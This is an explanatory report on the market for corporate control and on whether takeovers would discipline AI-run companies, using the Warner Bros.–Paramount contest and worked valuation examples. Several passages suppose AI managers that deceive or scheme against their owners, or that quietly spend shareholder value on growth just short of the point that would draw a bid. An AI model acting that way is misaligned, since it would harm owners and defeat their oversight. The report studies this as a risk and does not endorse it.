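# Hostile takeovers and activist investors as a check on managers when every bidder is run by AI

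## How control of a company changes hands

A hostile takeover is the purchase of a company against the wishes of its board. An activist investor buys a small part of a company and presses the people in charge to change course. Economists treat both as parts of the market for corporate control, in which management teams compete for the right to run a company by buying its shares or seeking seats on its board. The legal scholar Henry Manne set out the theory of this market in 1965. The market is one answer to the old problem of how people who own a company but do not run it can remove managers who run it badly.

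This report concerns public companies, whose shares anyone can buy on a stock exchange. Shareholders own such a company in a limited sense. Each share carries a claim on whatever profit the company pays out and, usually, one vote. Shareholders elect a board of directors, normally once a year. The board hires the chief executive, sets their pay and can fire them. It also approves the largest decisions and leaves the rest to managers. Jonathan Macey of Yale Law School, writing for the reference site Econlib, counts this division of labour as a great advantage of public companies. It lets doctors and factory workers invest their savings in businesses they wouldn't know how to run, and lets talented managers run businesses without much money of their own.

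Economists use the term "agency problem" for the gap between what owners want and what the managers they hired do. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932) that shareholding in America's largest corporations had spread so widely that no single owner held enough shares to command the managers. Control had passed to the managers, who often owned very little of the company.

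Shareholders can vote the directors out, but hardly any of them find it worth the trouble. Suppose managers are about to waste $100 million, and a shareholder with one ten-thousandth of the shares could stop them by spending $50,000 on lawyers and letters. That shareholder's part of the saving is $10,000, so the sensible course is to do nothing and hope that someone else pays. Many shareholders don't even find out how well the managers are doing, because that also costs more than it returns. Selling the shares is cheaper, and if enough shareholders sell, the price falls, which makes the company a bargain for anyone who could run it better.

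### Five routes to control

In an **agreed merger**, the two boards negotiate a price and sign a contract. The target's shareholders then vote, but they can only accept or reject the deal their board has agreed to. The buyer pays in cash, its own shares, or a mixture of the two. The target's directors usually leave, along with some executives, who often receive payments they negotiated in advance. If the buyer pays entirely in cash, the target's old shareholders no longer have a stake or a say in the company.

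In a **tender offer**, the buyer offers to purchase shares directly from the shareholders at a stated price. Shareholders do not vote on the offer, and each decides individually whether to sell. Once the buyer holds a majority of the votes, it can elect a new board, which can then dismiss the managers.

A takeover that would make every shareholder richer can fail when each decides alone whether to sell. Macey illustrates this free-rider problem with a company of 101 shares trading at $1.00. The bidder owns one share, and two strangers own 50 each. The bidder offers $1.40 apiece for 50 shares, and everyone expects the shares to be worth $2.00 under the new management. Each stranger does best by keeping her shares and letting the other one sell, but if both reason this way, nobody sells and the takeover fails.

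A **hostile bid** is an attempt to buy a company against its board's wishes. Typically the bidder has approached the board, been refused, and then made a tender offer directly to the shareholders. The shareholders would then decide, but most large companies have a defence called the poison pill. Once a hostile buyer's stake passes a threshold (Macey gives 15 or 25 percent as typical), every other shareholder gets the right to buy new shares at a steep discount. This dilutes the buyer's stake and makes finishing the purchase ruinously expensive. A hostile bidder therefore needs either the board's consent or a different board. It pays for the shares only if it wins, but it pays its bankers and lawyers win or lose. The incumbent directors and top managers are the people most likely to leave after a takeover.

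A **proxy fight** can replace the board. Few shareholders attend company meetings. Most send a proxy, which authorizes someone else to cast their votes, and the challenger competes with the board to collect these proxies. The challenger pays for its own campaign, while the company, and therefore its shareholders, pays for the board's. Directors who lose the vote leave, and the new board decides whether the chief executive leaves too. The shareholders still own the company. A bidder can also combine the two methods by winning the board first and having the new directors cancel the pill.

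An **activist campaign** needs the least money. An activist fund is a hedge fund that buys a minority stake in a company and presses for changes in its management, strategy or ownership. It might ask for a seat on the board, the closure of a division or the sale of the whole company. The board decides whether to agree, knowing that a refusal may lead to a proxy fight. The fund pays for its stake and its campaign, but all shareholders share any gain in proportion to their holdings. A director or the chief executive sometimes leaves as a result, though often nobody does.

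### The fight for Warner Bros. Discovery

The contest for Warner Bros. Discovery involved all five routes within thirteen months, though some were only threatened. Warner owned a film studio, the streaming service HBO Max and cable networks including CNN. In June 2025 its management announced a plan to split the company in two. Paramount, which David Ellison's company Skydance had just bought for $8 billion, wanted to buy all of Warner before the split took effect.

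Lichtenberg (2025), in *Paramount rips Warner's sale 'process' as it reveals 2-year-long pursuit*, takes the early bids from Paramount's own regulatory filing, so the account gives only Paramount's side. Warner's shares were at $12.54 before the press reported Paramount's interest. Paramount offered $19 a share in mid-September, $22 on 30 September, $25.50 on 20 November and $30, all in cash, on 4 December. The $22 proposal also offered Warner's chief executive, David Zaslav, a job as co-chief executive and co-chairman of the combined company, which would be odd if the point of the takeover were to remove him.

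Warner's board turned Paramount down and on 4 December signed a deal with Netflix. Netflix would pay $27.75 a share, in cash and Netflix stock, but only for the studio and the streaming business. Warner's shareholders would keep the cable networks as a separate company, so comparing the two offers meant valuing the networks. Paramount's headline price was $2.25 a share higher. Leaving aside debt adjustments and the risk that regulators would block either deal, anyone who thought the networks were worth more than that should have preferred Netflix's offer. Paramount put the networks' value to shareholders at zero.

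On 8 December Paramount made a hostile tender offer of $30 a share, which Paramount (2025) described as a premium of 139 percent over the $12.54 price. (A takeover premium is the amount by which a bid exceeds the share price before the bid.) On 7 January Warner Bros. Discovery (2026) announced that its directors had unanimously advised shareholders to refuse, citing the costs of the offer and a greater risk that the deal would never close. Five days later Paramount (2026) told Warner's shareholders in a letter that it would nominate board candidates and solicit votes against the Netflix deal. Paramount had also sued in Delaware to make the board disclose how it had valued the networks. According to TheWrap's *Activist Investor Ancora Holdings Builds $200 Million Warner Bros. Stake*, the activist fund Ancora, which held less than 1 percent of Warner, accused the board of failing to engage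 with Paramount and threatened a proxy fight.

The struggle ended before either contest for votes was complete. Paramount raised its price to $31, and on 26 February 2026 it announced that Warner's board had found the new offer superior. Netflix had four business days to match it but withdrew. Warner and Paramount signed a merger agreement dated 27 February, so the hostile bid ended as an agreed merger. Warner's shareholders approved it on 23 April. Lawsuits then delayed the deal, and Manfredi (2026), in *Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery's $110 Billion Merger Closes*, counts twelve state attorneys general among the opponents. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant*, reports that the deal closed on 6 October 2026 at $81 billion, or nearly $111 billion with debt. The merged company took the name Skydance.

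Under the terms Paramount (2026) published in February, the Ellison family trust would provide $45.7 billion of equity, and Bank of America, Citi and the investment firm Apollo would provide $57.5 billion of debt. Paramount also covered the $2.8 billion that Warner owed Netflix for breaking their agreement. Grantham-Philips notes that Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates helped fund the purchase, and that Paramount expected investors from the three countries to hold almost half of the new company's equity, without voting rights.

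Zaslav left with $606.1 million, all of it from his shares and stock options, according to The A.V. Club's *David Zaslav pockets $606 million as he bids buh-bye to Warner Bros* (2026). Warner's finance chief also left, while its head of streaming moved to a senior post at Skydance. Shareholders had opposed executive pay in two non-binding votes. In April they voted against the merger-related payouts by more than four to one, according to Axios' *Warner Bros. Discovery shareholders approve Paramount Skydance deal* (2026). In June they rejected Zaslav's pay for the previous year by 1.31 billion shares to 244.5 million, according to Manfredi's *Warner Bros. Shareholders Reject David Zaslav's $165 Million Pay Package for 2025* (2026).

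The final price was 147 percent above $12.54, according to Quartz (2026). Macey puts the average gain for a target's shareholders at 40 to 50 percent, so Warner's was not typical. The sale also doesn't clearly show bad managers being punished. Two rich bidders wanted the same studio, which raises the price however well the managers have performed, and Paramount described its aim largely in terms of size, promising a "scaled Hollywood champion". Paramount also had a controlling shareholder. As long as Skydance has one, a hostile bid like the one it made for Warner cannot succeed against it unless the Ellisons agree to sell.

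### What "AI-run" means

People made the decisions in the Warner fight, whatever software their bankers used. Ellison's last attempt to prevent the Netflix deal was a text message to Zaslav. An AI-run bidder would be a company or fund, whoever legally owns it, whose AI system in effect decides what to buy, how much to pay, and how to run what it buys. Companies can hand over these decisions in stages, so it helps to distinguish four arrangements.

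**AI advises human managers.** The system searches for targets, estimates values or drafts documents, and people make the decisions. Activist investing had reached this stage by 2026. Law360's *Activists Shift Focus To M&A, AI In Quieter Proxy Season* (2026) cites a report by the data firm Diligent Market Intelligence, which found activists increasingly using AI to identify targets in the first half of the year. A fund that works this way is not AI-run, since its managers still decide whether to buy and what to demand. The distinction is less clear if a model screens five thousand companies and the managers look only at its top ten, because the model's ranking has then determined much of the choice.

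**AI decides under an active human board.** The AI sets budgets and prices, hires people and perhaps picks acquisitions. The directors question it, have other sources of information, and sometimes refuse. Trials so far have been tiny. In Anthropic's Project Vend, begun in 2025, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's own office while staff watched, with mixed results. IBTimes UK's *AI Is Coming for CEOs' Jobs Next* (2026) describes a more ambitious plan. Skyfall AI, a startup founded by former Microsoft executives, said in July 2026 that it would spend $1 million on a small software or online retail business and give an AI system the chief executive's entire job. If the plan is carried out as described and the founders supervise, a real company would be at this stage, though Warner cost about 81,000 times as much.

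**AI decides and the board signs.** The directors approve whatever the AI system proposes. They remain formally in charge, because the law in Delaware and many other places requires directors to be human. Outsiders would struggle to detect this arrangement, because they can't tell from unanimous votes who did the thinking. Warner's directors, for example, were unanimous in January that shareholders should refuse Paramount and unanimous in February that Paramount had the better offer. Better evidence would be whether the directors have information that the AI system did not supply, and whether they have ever overruled it. No public company is known to operate like this as of late 2026, but one that did would have little reason to disclose it.

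A company run by an AI system might have no human owner, even at the end of a chain of other companies. This could happen if a ring of companies owned one another, though no such company is known to exist. A takeover of such a company would have no human shareholders to protect, but the company could still matter a great deal as a bidder. Macey is not very worried about buyers who pay too much, because the buyers themselves bear the loss. An ownerless bidder might have lenders, but no human owner would bear that loss.

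No market yet exists in which AI runs every bidder, so claims about one are inferences from human takeovers and small trials of AI managers. In such a market, a badly run company's shares could still fall, and a bidder could still buy them and install new management. That management would be another AI system, which might run the company for its owners or might be growth-seeking, expanding the company past the point where that benefits them. If AI systems ran both the companies and all the bidders, takeovers and activist campaigns might still serve human shareholders, or they might only replace one growth-seeking AI management with another.

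## The case that takeovers discipline any manager, human or AI

Henry Manne's theory of takeovers does not depend on the manager being human. He published it in *Mergers and the Market for Corporate Control* (1965), which contains no mathematics or statistical tests. Economists then thought of mergers mainly in terms of competition, as a way for companies to raise prices or to produce more cheaply on a larger scale. As McChesney (1999) recounts in *Manne, Mergers, and the Market for Corporate Control*, Manne added another reason to merge, which is that control of a company is a valuable asset in itself because whoever has it can replace the managers.

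### From bad management to a new board

The argument begins with managers who run a company badly, whether through laziness or a fondness for expensive projects. Profits fall short of what the same assets could earn. Investors notice, and the share price drops. Anyone who could run the company properly then has a reason to buy it, because the price reflects bad management and the shares will be worth more under good management. The buyer acquires a majority, installs a new board and profits from the rise in value. Managers elsewhere see this and take more care of their own share price.

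Small shareholders can benefit from takeovers without organizing or even paying attention. Manne wrote that the greatest benefits of takeovers "probably inure to those least conscious of" them. This was his answer to Berle and Means, who had worried that scattered shareholders could not command their managers. A doctor with 100 shares still can't command anyone, but she benefits if a bidder finds it profitable to fire managers who are wasting her money.

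The argument relies heavily on the share price. Manne called it a fundamental premise that there is "a high positive correlation between corporate managerial efficiency and the market price" of a company's shares. He argued in a footnote that intelligence rather than ignorance determines prices in the end, even if most people who trade shares know little about the companies. Lehn (1999), in *Some Observations on Henry Manne's Contributions to Financial Economics*, says this footnote contains the essence of the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that share prices already reflect the available information.

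Even if the correlation between management quality and share price is high, a particular company can be an exception. Suppose waste has brought the true value of a share down to $70, but investors believe an exciting story about growth and pay $95. A buyer who could make the share worth $100 has only $5 a share to cover the premium and legal fees, so the managers are probably safe from a takeover until investors stop believing the story.

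McChesney notes that Manne wrote only in general terms of greater efficiency and never specified how new managers would raise a company's value. This is a gap in the theory, but it also makes the theory easy to extend to AI managers. A buyer who expects to earn more from a chain of warehouses doesn't need to know whether the current manager is lazy, mistaken or an AI with an unusual objective.

The US government adopted the argument twenty years later, when *The Market for Corporate Control*, a chapter of the 1985 *Economic Report of the President*, used it to oppose further federal regulation of takeovers. According to the chapter, managers' best protection against a takeover is a share price that is high relative to what outsiders think the company could be worth. Takeovers can therefore correct honest mistakes as well as selfishness. Managers who wrongly believe they are maximizing the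 company's value won't change course by themselves, and bonuses tied to the share price may not help, but an outsider who disagrees can bid for the company. This would be useful with AI managers, whose intentions are hard to establish. A bidder would have to estimate what the company could earn, which is difficult, but would not have to work out whether the AI system was deceiving anyone.

Because most managers never face a bid, much of the theory's practical importance depends on the threat of one. Burkart and Panunzi (2006), in *Takeovers*, a survey of the research, report that managers who lose their jobs after a takeover do not easily find another senior post. They also cite a finding that almost a quarter of large American corporations received a hostile bid during the 1980s. A chief executive considering a doubtful acquisition in 1986 therefore had reason to worry that it would attract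 a bidder. Some economists credit this threat for the restructuring that many managers carried out in those years at companies that were never taken over.

Supporters can argue that takeovers would discipline an AI manager even if it didn't care about losing its position, because takeovers work by replacing managers as well as by threatening them. If the AI system wants to keep running the company, perhaps because it wants the company to grow, the threat of a takeover gives it a reason to keep the share price up. If it doesn't mind being replaced, the threat has no effect, but a buyer can still remove it. The second case costs shareholders more, because they must wait for an actual bid.

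### Management teams as competitors

Michael Jensen and Richard Ruback gave the theory its best-known later form in a 1983 survey of the evidence. In their account, teams of managers compete for control, and the incumbents are one of those teams. Shareholders are mostly passive. They accept the best offer and owe the incumbents no loyalty.

When several teams bid, shareholders can get more than the minimum a lone bidder would have to pay. Suppose a share trades at $70, and one team could make it worth $100 and another $92. Leaving costs aside, the second team drops out at $92 and the first wins by paying slightly more. The sellers gain about $22 a share, and the company goes to the team that can make it most valuable. This is the standard model of an open auction, but Burkart and Panunzi point out that real contests look different. First bids usually include a large premium, partly to persuade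 rivals that competing isn't worth the cost of investigating the target. A high first bid can therefore win even when another team could make the company more valuable.

The incumbent managers can win too, by running the company well enough that no other team can profitably outbid them. In Jensen and Ruback's account, an AI management team would be another competitor, and shareholders would have no reason to treat its offer differently from anyone else's. The auction helps shareholders only if the bidders are independent, which is uncertain if they all use the same AI model.

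### A share at $70 that could be worth $100

A simple example shows both why the theory is attractive and where it is weak. A company's shares trade at $70 but would be worth $100 under good management. A bidder offers $85 a share and spends another $2.50 a share on bankers, lawyers and research. If everyone sells, the shareholders gain $15 a share and the bidder, having spent $87.50, gains $12.50. Together they receive $27.50 of the $30 a share that better management creates, and the remaining $2.50 goes to the advisers.

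Shareholders do best when the fear of a bid is enough to make managers run the company properly. The share price then rises to $100, shareholders gain the full $30, and nobody pays bankers' fees. But managers can stop short of $100, once the price is high enough to make a bid unprofitable.

In the example, the premium and costs total $17.50, or 25 percent of the $70 market price. If a bidder always has to spend 25 percent more than the market price, a bid for a share that could be worth $100 is profitable only when the share trades below $80, since $80 plus a quarter of $80 is $100. In general, if a share could be worth V and the premium and costs are a fraction k of the market price, a bid is profitable only when the price is below V/(1+k). Managers who keep the price at $81 can therefore waste $19 of every $100 of potential value without attracting a bid from anyone who calculates correctly.

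The legal scholar John Coffee made this objection in 1984 in *Regulating the Market for Corporate Control*, arguing that because bidders must pay such large premiums, takeovers can correct only gross mismanagement and not mere mediocrity. How badly managers can perform without attracting a bid depends a lot on which premium one uses. At Macey's average of 40 to 50 percent, a $100 share would have to fall to between $67 and $71 before a bid became profitable, even with no other costs. Burkart and Panunzi report average gains of 15 to 30 percent from American studies of share prices around deal announcements, which would put the threshold between $77 and $87.

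But an average premium probably overstates the protection. Bidders and shareholders split the gain from a takeover partly through the premium, so it should be smaller when there is less to gain. If managers have let a $100 share slip to $85, a bidder could offer $90, a premium of just under 6 percent, spend $2.50 a share on the bid, and still make $7.50 by restoring the share to $100. Coffee's objection holds in full only if shareholders would refuse such an offer. They might, particularly if they expect a better one.

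The market price can also rise before anyone bids. If investors in the $70 company think there is an even chance of an $85 offer, they will pay about $77.50 for a share today. Shareholders gain, but the higher price makes the company more expensive for a bidder and may make the managers look better than they are.

Slack of this kind could be a larger problem with AI managers. In the 1960s, Robin Marris built a theory of the firm around managers who pursue growth and accept the risk of takeover as a limit on it. A human executive who enjoys building an empire has only a vague idea of how far the share price can fall before someone bids. A capable AI system with the same goal could estimate that threshold and spend almost up to it. If a company could be worth $100 billion and bidders would step in only below $80 billion, the system could spend nearly $20 billion on growth that does the shareholders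 no good. This is an inference, but it assumes only that the AI system pursues growth and is good at finance. Takeovers would still limit the waste, which might be far greater without them.

### Why would anyone sell at $85?

The example also assumed that shareholders would accept $85 for something about to be worth $100. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart showed in 1980 why they might not, by considering a company with so many shareholders that no single shareholder's decision affects the result. Macey's two strangers, each waiting for the other to sell, were a small version of this free-rider problem.

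Suppose a shareholder owns 100 shares of the $70 company, and the bidder offers $85 a share on condition that at least half the shares are sold to it. If too few people sell, the offer lapses and her shares are worth $7,000 whatever she decided. If enough people sell, she gets $8,500 by selling but has shares worth $10,000 by keeping them, so she does better to keep them. The other shareholders are in the same position, so nobody sells, and each is left with shares worth $70 in a badly run company.

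The bidder can succeed by offering the full $100, but then it gains nothing on the shares and loses the $2.50 it spent on the bid. Burkart and Panunzi point out that this result doesn't depend on how large the improvement is. It also doesn't require shareholders to know that the shares will be worth $100. They know that the bidder expects to profit, so any price it offers must be less than it thinks the shares will be worth.

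If nothing else were involved, there would be hardly any takeovers of companies with scattered shareholders, but there are many. Economists have proposed several ways the buyer can keep some of the gain, and these have very different effects in the example.

| What the buyer does | Bid per share | Buyer's profit per share of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | $100 | –$2.50 |
| Buys 5 percent of the shares at $70 beforehand | $100 | –$1.00 |
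| Buys 10 percent of the shares at $70 beforehand | $100 | $0.50 |
| Loads the company with $10 a share of debt and keeps the money | $90 | $7.50 |
| Forces the last holders to sell at the bid price | $85 | $12.50 |

**Buying a stake beforehand** works because the bidder makes the full $30 on every share it bought at $70, even if it makes nothing on the rest. In the example, it needs 8.3 percent of the company to cover its costs. It has to buy quietly, since the price will rise once people know it is planning a bid. American rules require an investor to disclose a stake once it passes 5 percent, so a bidder may have trouble getting enough shares cheaply. Burkart and Panunzi cite studies in which bidders who already owned a stake earned more and succeeded more often.

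A **squeeze-out** right lets a buyer who has nearly all the shares force the remaining shareholders to sell. European takeover law sets the threshold at 90 percent and lets member states raise it to 95. If the bidder makes its offer conditional on reaching that threshold, a shareholder who holds out gets the same $85 as everyone else instead of keeping a share worth $100, so they may as well sell. This removes the free-rider problem and explains how the original $85 bid could succeed.

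Debt reduces what shareholders can get by refusing to sell. The buyer borrows against the company's own assets to help pay for the purchase. Because the company must now repay the loan, each remaining share is worth $90 instead of $100, so a bid of $90 is enough to persuade shareholders to sell.

Grossman and Hart themselves suggested letting the successful buyer take some value from the remaining shareholders. The buyer might, for example, have the company sell its products cheaply to another business that the buyer owns. This has much the same effect as the debt. Its cruder forms are theft, but Grossman and Hart argued that allowing some of it could leave small shareholders better off. If the law prevents buyers from keeping any more of the gain than other shareholders get, nobody bids, and the shareholders never receive the premium.

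That trade-off would look less attractive if AI ran the buyers. A system that can find hundreds of small, legal ways to move money out of a company could finance takeovers more easily, but it would be a worse owner to be left with. But Burkart and Panunzi infer from the size of takeover premiums that buyers in advanced economies can't take very much. They conclude that too few worthwhile takeovers occur, which supports Coffee's doubts about discipline with a different argument.

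### When the bidders are AI-run

People who expect takeovers to keep disciplining managers in an AI-run economy can also argue that sellers get paid whatever the bidder's motives are, that bidders still have to raise the money, and that AI should make more companies worth bidding for.

The first point is strongest when the bidder pays cash. Suppose an AI-run company buys all the $70 shares at $85 only to get bigger, and then runs the business no better than before. The sellers still gain $15 a share. The buyer's owners have paid $87.50 a share for something worth $70, so they lose $17.50. If the buyer is even worse than the old managers and the share is soon worth $50, its owners lose $37.50. The sellers still keep their $15, and they don't have to understand or trust the AI system that bought their company.

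A premium from a foolish bidder protects only shareholders who sell for cash. Those who receive the buyer's shares are exposed to its next mistake. Someone who owns equal numbers of shares in both companies through an index fund (a fund that buys shares in every large company) gains $15 a share on the target and loses $17.50 a share on the bidder. Many people invest this way, so the premium partly moves money between their own holdings, and bankers take a fee.

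On average, takeovers by human managers haven't been that bad. Burkart and Panunzi report that most studies find a combined gain of about 1 to 3 percent for the buyer's and target's shareholders. Nearly all of it goes to the target's shareholders, while the buyers' returns range from about minus 5 to plus 5 percent. So the sellers' gains do not come entirely from the buyers' losses. They also report that buyers do better when their managers own more of the company's shares, which is less comforting if an AI manager owns none.

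A bid can also pressure shareholders into selling at a loss. Suppose a share is worth $70, and a bad buyer who would reduce its value to $50 offers $60. If everyone expects the bid to succeed, each shareholder would rather take $60 than be left with $50, so they all sell. Economists call this the pressure to tender. Burkart and Panunzi doubt that it happens often, because studies consistently find large gains for sellers. A rule that a bid can proceed only if a majority of shareholders vote for it would solve the problem. Shareholders could then vote against the $60 offer without the risk of being left with shares worth $50.

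The need to raise money should stop some foolish bids before they reach the shareholders. An AI-run bidder with a bad plan would have to convince lenders that they will be repaid and satisfy equity investors about what they will own. Even Paramount, with the Ellison family's money behind it, had to borrow heavily to buy Warner. But this test depends on the judgment of the people or systems applying it. If AI systems also make the lending decisions and favor growth as strongly as the bidder does, borrowing could be easy.

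The companies most inclined to make too many acquisitions often need to borrow the least. Burkart and Panunzi find that bidders tend to have plenty of spare cash and relatively little debt. Companies with more spare cash are also more likely to make acquisitions that hurt their own shareholders. An AI manager that kept profits inside the company for several years could finance a good deal of empire-building without raising outside money. The need for financing is therefore a stronger check on a new AI-run fund with no money than on an AI-run company with $50 billion in the bank.

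### What cheaper research would change

Takeovers have spread to companies that once seemed safe from them. When Manne wrote, American commercial banks generally could not lend money for takeovers. By the 1980s new methods of financing had appeared, including the high-risk "junk" bonds sold by the bank Drexel Burnham. According to the 1985 government chapter, managers of the largest corporations, who were used to thinking of themselves as buyers, found that they could also be targets. Before 1976 the largest acquisition on record was worth $3.3 billion in 1983 dollars. By the time the chapter appeared, the record was $13.3 billion.

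AI could remove a different obstacle, bidders' ignorance about the companies they might buy. Manne observed that managers know why their company performs as it does, while outsiders have to guess. A bidder may spend months studying contracts, factories and customers before it can judge whether a $70 share could be worth $100. If AI systems could do most of that work in a day, bidders could examine thousands of companies that nobody bothers with now, including small ones where the gain wouldn't currently cover the fixed costs of a bid.

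Lowering bidders' costs with AI would have a modest effect on Coffee's slack. Suppose AI cuts the bidder's costs from $2.50 to $0.50 a share, and the premium at a market price of $70 is still $15. Costs and premium together fall from 25 to about 22 percent of the market price, so a $100 share has to drop below about $82 instead of $80 before a bid pays. The premium is the larger part of the expense, and better research does little to reduce it. Cheap research might even raise the premium by allowing more bidders to compete.

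Cheaper research matters much more for a bidder who must pay the full $100 and depends for its profit on shares it bought beforehand. Cutting its costs from $2.50 to $0.50 lowers the stake it needs to break even from 8.3 percent of the company to 1.7 percent, which it could buy without reaching the 5 percent at which American investors must disclose a stake. Takeovers that the free-rider problem now prevents could become profitable, although by a narrow margin. This is the best reason to think that AI would make more companies contestable. It assumes that the bidder can still buy quietly at $70, when other investors may have AI systems looking for such purchases. It also leaves out the target's defences, such as the poison pill, which better research does not remove.

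### Would the owners keep the gains?

A broader version of this case appeared in a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper which argues that people could lose control of the economy, the state and culture bit by bit as AI takes over the work. A commenter on the forum LessWrong doubted that this would happen to people who own capital, and expected humans to keep owning the companies, know what their AI systems were doing, and be able to redirect them. The podcast host Rob Wiblin similarly suggested in an interview that if people own all the AI systems, the profits those systems make should still be people's income.

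One of the paper's co-authors replied that owners already don't know what their companies are doing ("I have very little sense of what my current stocks are doing"), and that many chief executives don't seem to understand most of what happens in their companies either. AI systems might be easier to supervise than people, or their speed and scale might make them harder to supervise. The co-author also expected competition to push companies into giving AI systems real power over decisions, even if the systems had no legal rights. A chief executive who disliked something the company was doing to stay competitive could stop it at that company, but not at every rival.

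The commenter accepted the remark about ignorance but didn't think it mattered much, arguing that companies today mostly act in their shareholders' interests and that investors willingly put money into businesses they know little about. If AIs ran companies, the commenter thought, shareholders would naturally get most of the surplus. The commenter had assumed that AI systems would mostly not lie outrageously to their owners, but put the chance of scheming by systems able to replace humans at perhaps 20 percent.

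The commenter's evidence is that today's companies, with human managers, serve their shareholders fairly well. That seems broadly right, but it doesn't explain why. Boards, competition for customers, executive pay and the law may all contribute, and some of these might work less well with AI managers. Manne's theory offers one possible reason that doesn't require shareholders to know anything. The co-author's ignorance about the stocks does little harm if a better-informed buyer can make money by running those companies in their owners' interest, but it does more if every such buyer is an AI-run company whose own shareholders know just as little.

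## The case that one growth-seeking management would replace another

Manne's theory depends on there being a buyer who would run a badly managed company for the benefit of its shareholders. If every possible buyer favored expansion as much as the managers it would replace, takeovers would still happen and shareholders who sold would still collect a premium, but the company would go on growing too fast under different management. People who make this case accept that takeovers remove managers but doubt that the next managers would behave differently. Economists worked out much of this reasoning in the 1960s, with human managers in mind.

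### Managers who want growth

*A Model of the "Managerial" Enterprise* (Marris, 1963) describes managers who want their company to grow as fast as it safely can. Their salary, power and status tend to rise with the company's size. Marris also assumed that managers seldom move between companies, so they get ahead by enlarging the one they already work for.

Growth becomes more expensive as it speeds up. Customers want only so much of a company's existing products, so the company has to launch new ones. Managers can supervise only a few launches properly at a time, and more launches fail as the pace increases. Entering another company's market also means spending on advertising and cutting prices. A little growth may raise profitability, but beyond some point faster growth lowers the return on the company's capital.

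Growth also uses up profits that could have gone to shareholders. If the company reinvests them at a worse return than shareholders could get elsewhere, this hurts its share price even as its capital grows. Marris measured this with the valuation ratio, which is the market value of a company divided by the book value of its capital (roughly what the company paid for its assets, less wear and tear). A low ratio attracts bidders, because they can buy a lot of capital cheaply and might earn more from it. *Takeovers and managerial choice* (Odagiri, 1981) describes managers who therefore choose the fastest growth that still keeps their company independent.

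The ratio follows from some simple accounting. Take a company with $1 of capital that earns a return of r a year. To grow at a rate of g, it must add g dollars of capital each year. If it neither borrows nor issues new shares, that money comes out of profit, which leaves r − g for dividends. The dividends then grow at g along with the company. Investors discount them at k, the annual return they could get on equally risky shares elsewhere. (In the last section k stood for a bidder's premium and costs.) Dividends that start at r − g and grow at g for ever are worth (r − g)/(k − g) today, provided that k is larger than g. Since the return depends on how fast the company grows, it becomes r(g), and the valuation ratio v is:

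v(g) = (r(g) − g) / (k − g)

If the company earns exactly what investors require, v is 1 at any growth rate. If it earns more, v is above 1.

Growth-seeking managers needn't be lazy. In *The value and growth of the firm* (1981), another chapter of the same book, Odagiri derives the relationship between value and growth in two stages. Managers first work out, for each possible growth rate, the workforce, output, advertising and research that would make the company most valuable. They then pick the growth rate, so a growth-seeking management can run every factory well and still build too many.

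### How far the valuation ratio can fall

An invented example shows how much room this gives managers. Suppose investors require a return of 10 percent a year (k = 0.10), and a company growing at rate g earns r(g) = 0.14 − 10g² on its capital. A company that doesn't grow then earns 14 percent, and one that grows at 5 percent a year earns 11.5 percent. The valuation ratio is 1.40 with no growth and peaks near 1.45 at about 2.3 percent growth a year, which is the rate shareholders would prefer.

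Suppose a hostile bidder would run the company at that ideal rate, but needs the same 25 percent for premium and costs as the bidder in the last section. It will bid only if the ratio falls below 1.45/1.25, or 1.16. Managers who know this can grow the company at about 5.8 percent a year without attracting a bid. If the company has $100 billion of capital, its shares are then worth $116 billion, instead of $145 billion at the ideal rate.

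The accounts wouldn't look alarming, because at 5.8 percent growth the company still earns 10.7 percent on its capital, more than investors require. The loss comes from the extra growth, which lowers the return on everything else, and an average return doesn't show that.

The analysis so far has assumed a raider who serves the shareholders, but Marris's definition of the takeover threat doesn't require this. Cleasby (1982), in *Economic Theory and Merger Behaviour*, quotes Marris as writing that a raider's valuation of a company depends on "the policy he would pursue" after winning it. The raider with the highest valuation sets the threat. Cleasby took this to mean that buyers run companies for profit more than the managers they replace do, which is plausible if somebody in the market wants profit. But if the best available raider also seeks growth and would run the company at a ratio of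 1.16, it gains nothing by buying at 1.16. It also needs a 25 percent gain, so it will wait until the ratio falls below about 0.93, and the incumbents can grow at 6.5 percent. If the best raider would run the company at 0.93, the floor drops again.

| How the best raider would run the company | Lowest safe valuation ratio | Growth rate at that ratio | Return on capital | Share of profit paid out |
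|---|---|---|---|---|
| For value, at 1.45 | 1.16 | 5.8% | 10.7% | 46% |
| At 1.16 | 0.93 | 6.5% | 9.8% | 33% |
| At 0.93 | 0.74 | 6.9% | 9.2% | 25% |

A company run for value would pay out 83 percent of its profit. If the slide continued forever, growth would approach 7.8 percent. A company growing at that rate reinvests everything it earns and never pays a dividend, so its shares are worthless.

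Each additional point of growth costs shareholders more than the last. Raising growth from 2.3 to 5.8 percent reduces the company's value by a fifth, and raising it from 5.8 to just 6.5 percent reduces the remaining value by another fifth. Human managers who also care about dividends on their own shares, or about their peace of mind, would probably stop well before the limit, but an AI system with a strong preference for growth might not.

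The example illustrates a mechanism but doesn't estimate its size. It assumes that growth is constant for ever, that profits pay for all of it, that managers know exactly where the floor is, and that every raider needs the same 25 percent. The formula for r(g) was also chosen for convenience and leaves out the initial rise in profitability that Marris expected from modest growth. In addition, companies can't all grow at 6.5 percent for ever in an economy that grows at 3 percent. They eventually compete for the same customers, and returns fall for all of them. Kuehn (1975), in *Takeover Raiders and The Growth Maximisation Hypothesis*, found a valuation limit of the kind Marris described, but this doesn't show that managers maximize growth.

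One value-seeking bidder can stop the slide if it has enough money. The threat to managers depends on the raider with the highest valuation, so this bidder restores the floor of 1.16 for every company it could afford to buy, even if all the other bidders are growth-seekers. But if 500 companies are trading at 0.93 and the bidder can absorb only two a year, most managers can reasonably accept the risk of being bought.

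Lenders can slow a growth-seeking buyer by making it pay out cash. In the example, a company with $100 billion of capital that grows at 6.5 percent has about $3.2 billion a year left after reinvestment. If the buyer had it take on $60 billion of debt at 7 percent interest, it would owe $4.2 billion a year, but it would only have to slow to about 6.1 percent growth to free enough cash. Lenders who also demanded repayment of the loan, or limited new investment until the loan was repaid, would slow it more.

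A dividend rule works better in this example. If the company's charter requires it to pay out at least half its profit, growth cannot exceed 5.5 percent and the valuation ratio cannot fall below 1.22, even if no takeover ever happens. Managers could get around the rule by funding growth with debt or new shares, so shareholders would need to control borrowing and share issues too.

### Why growth-seekers might win the bidding

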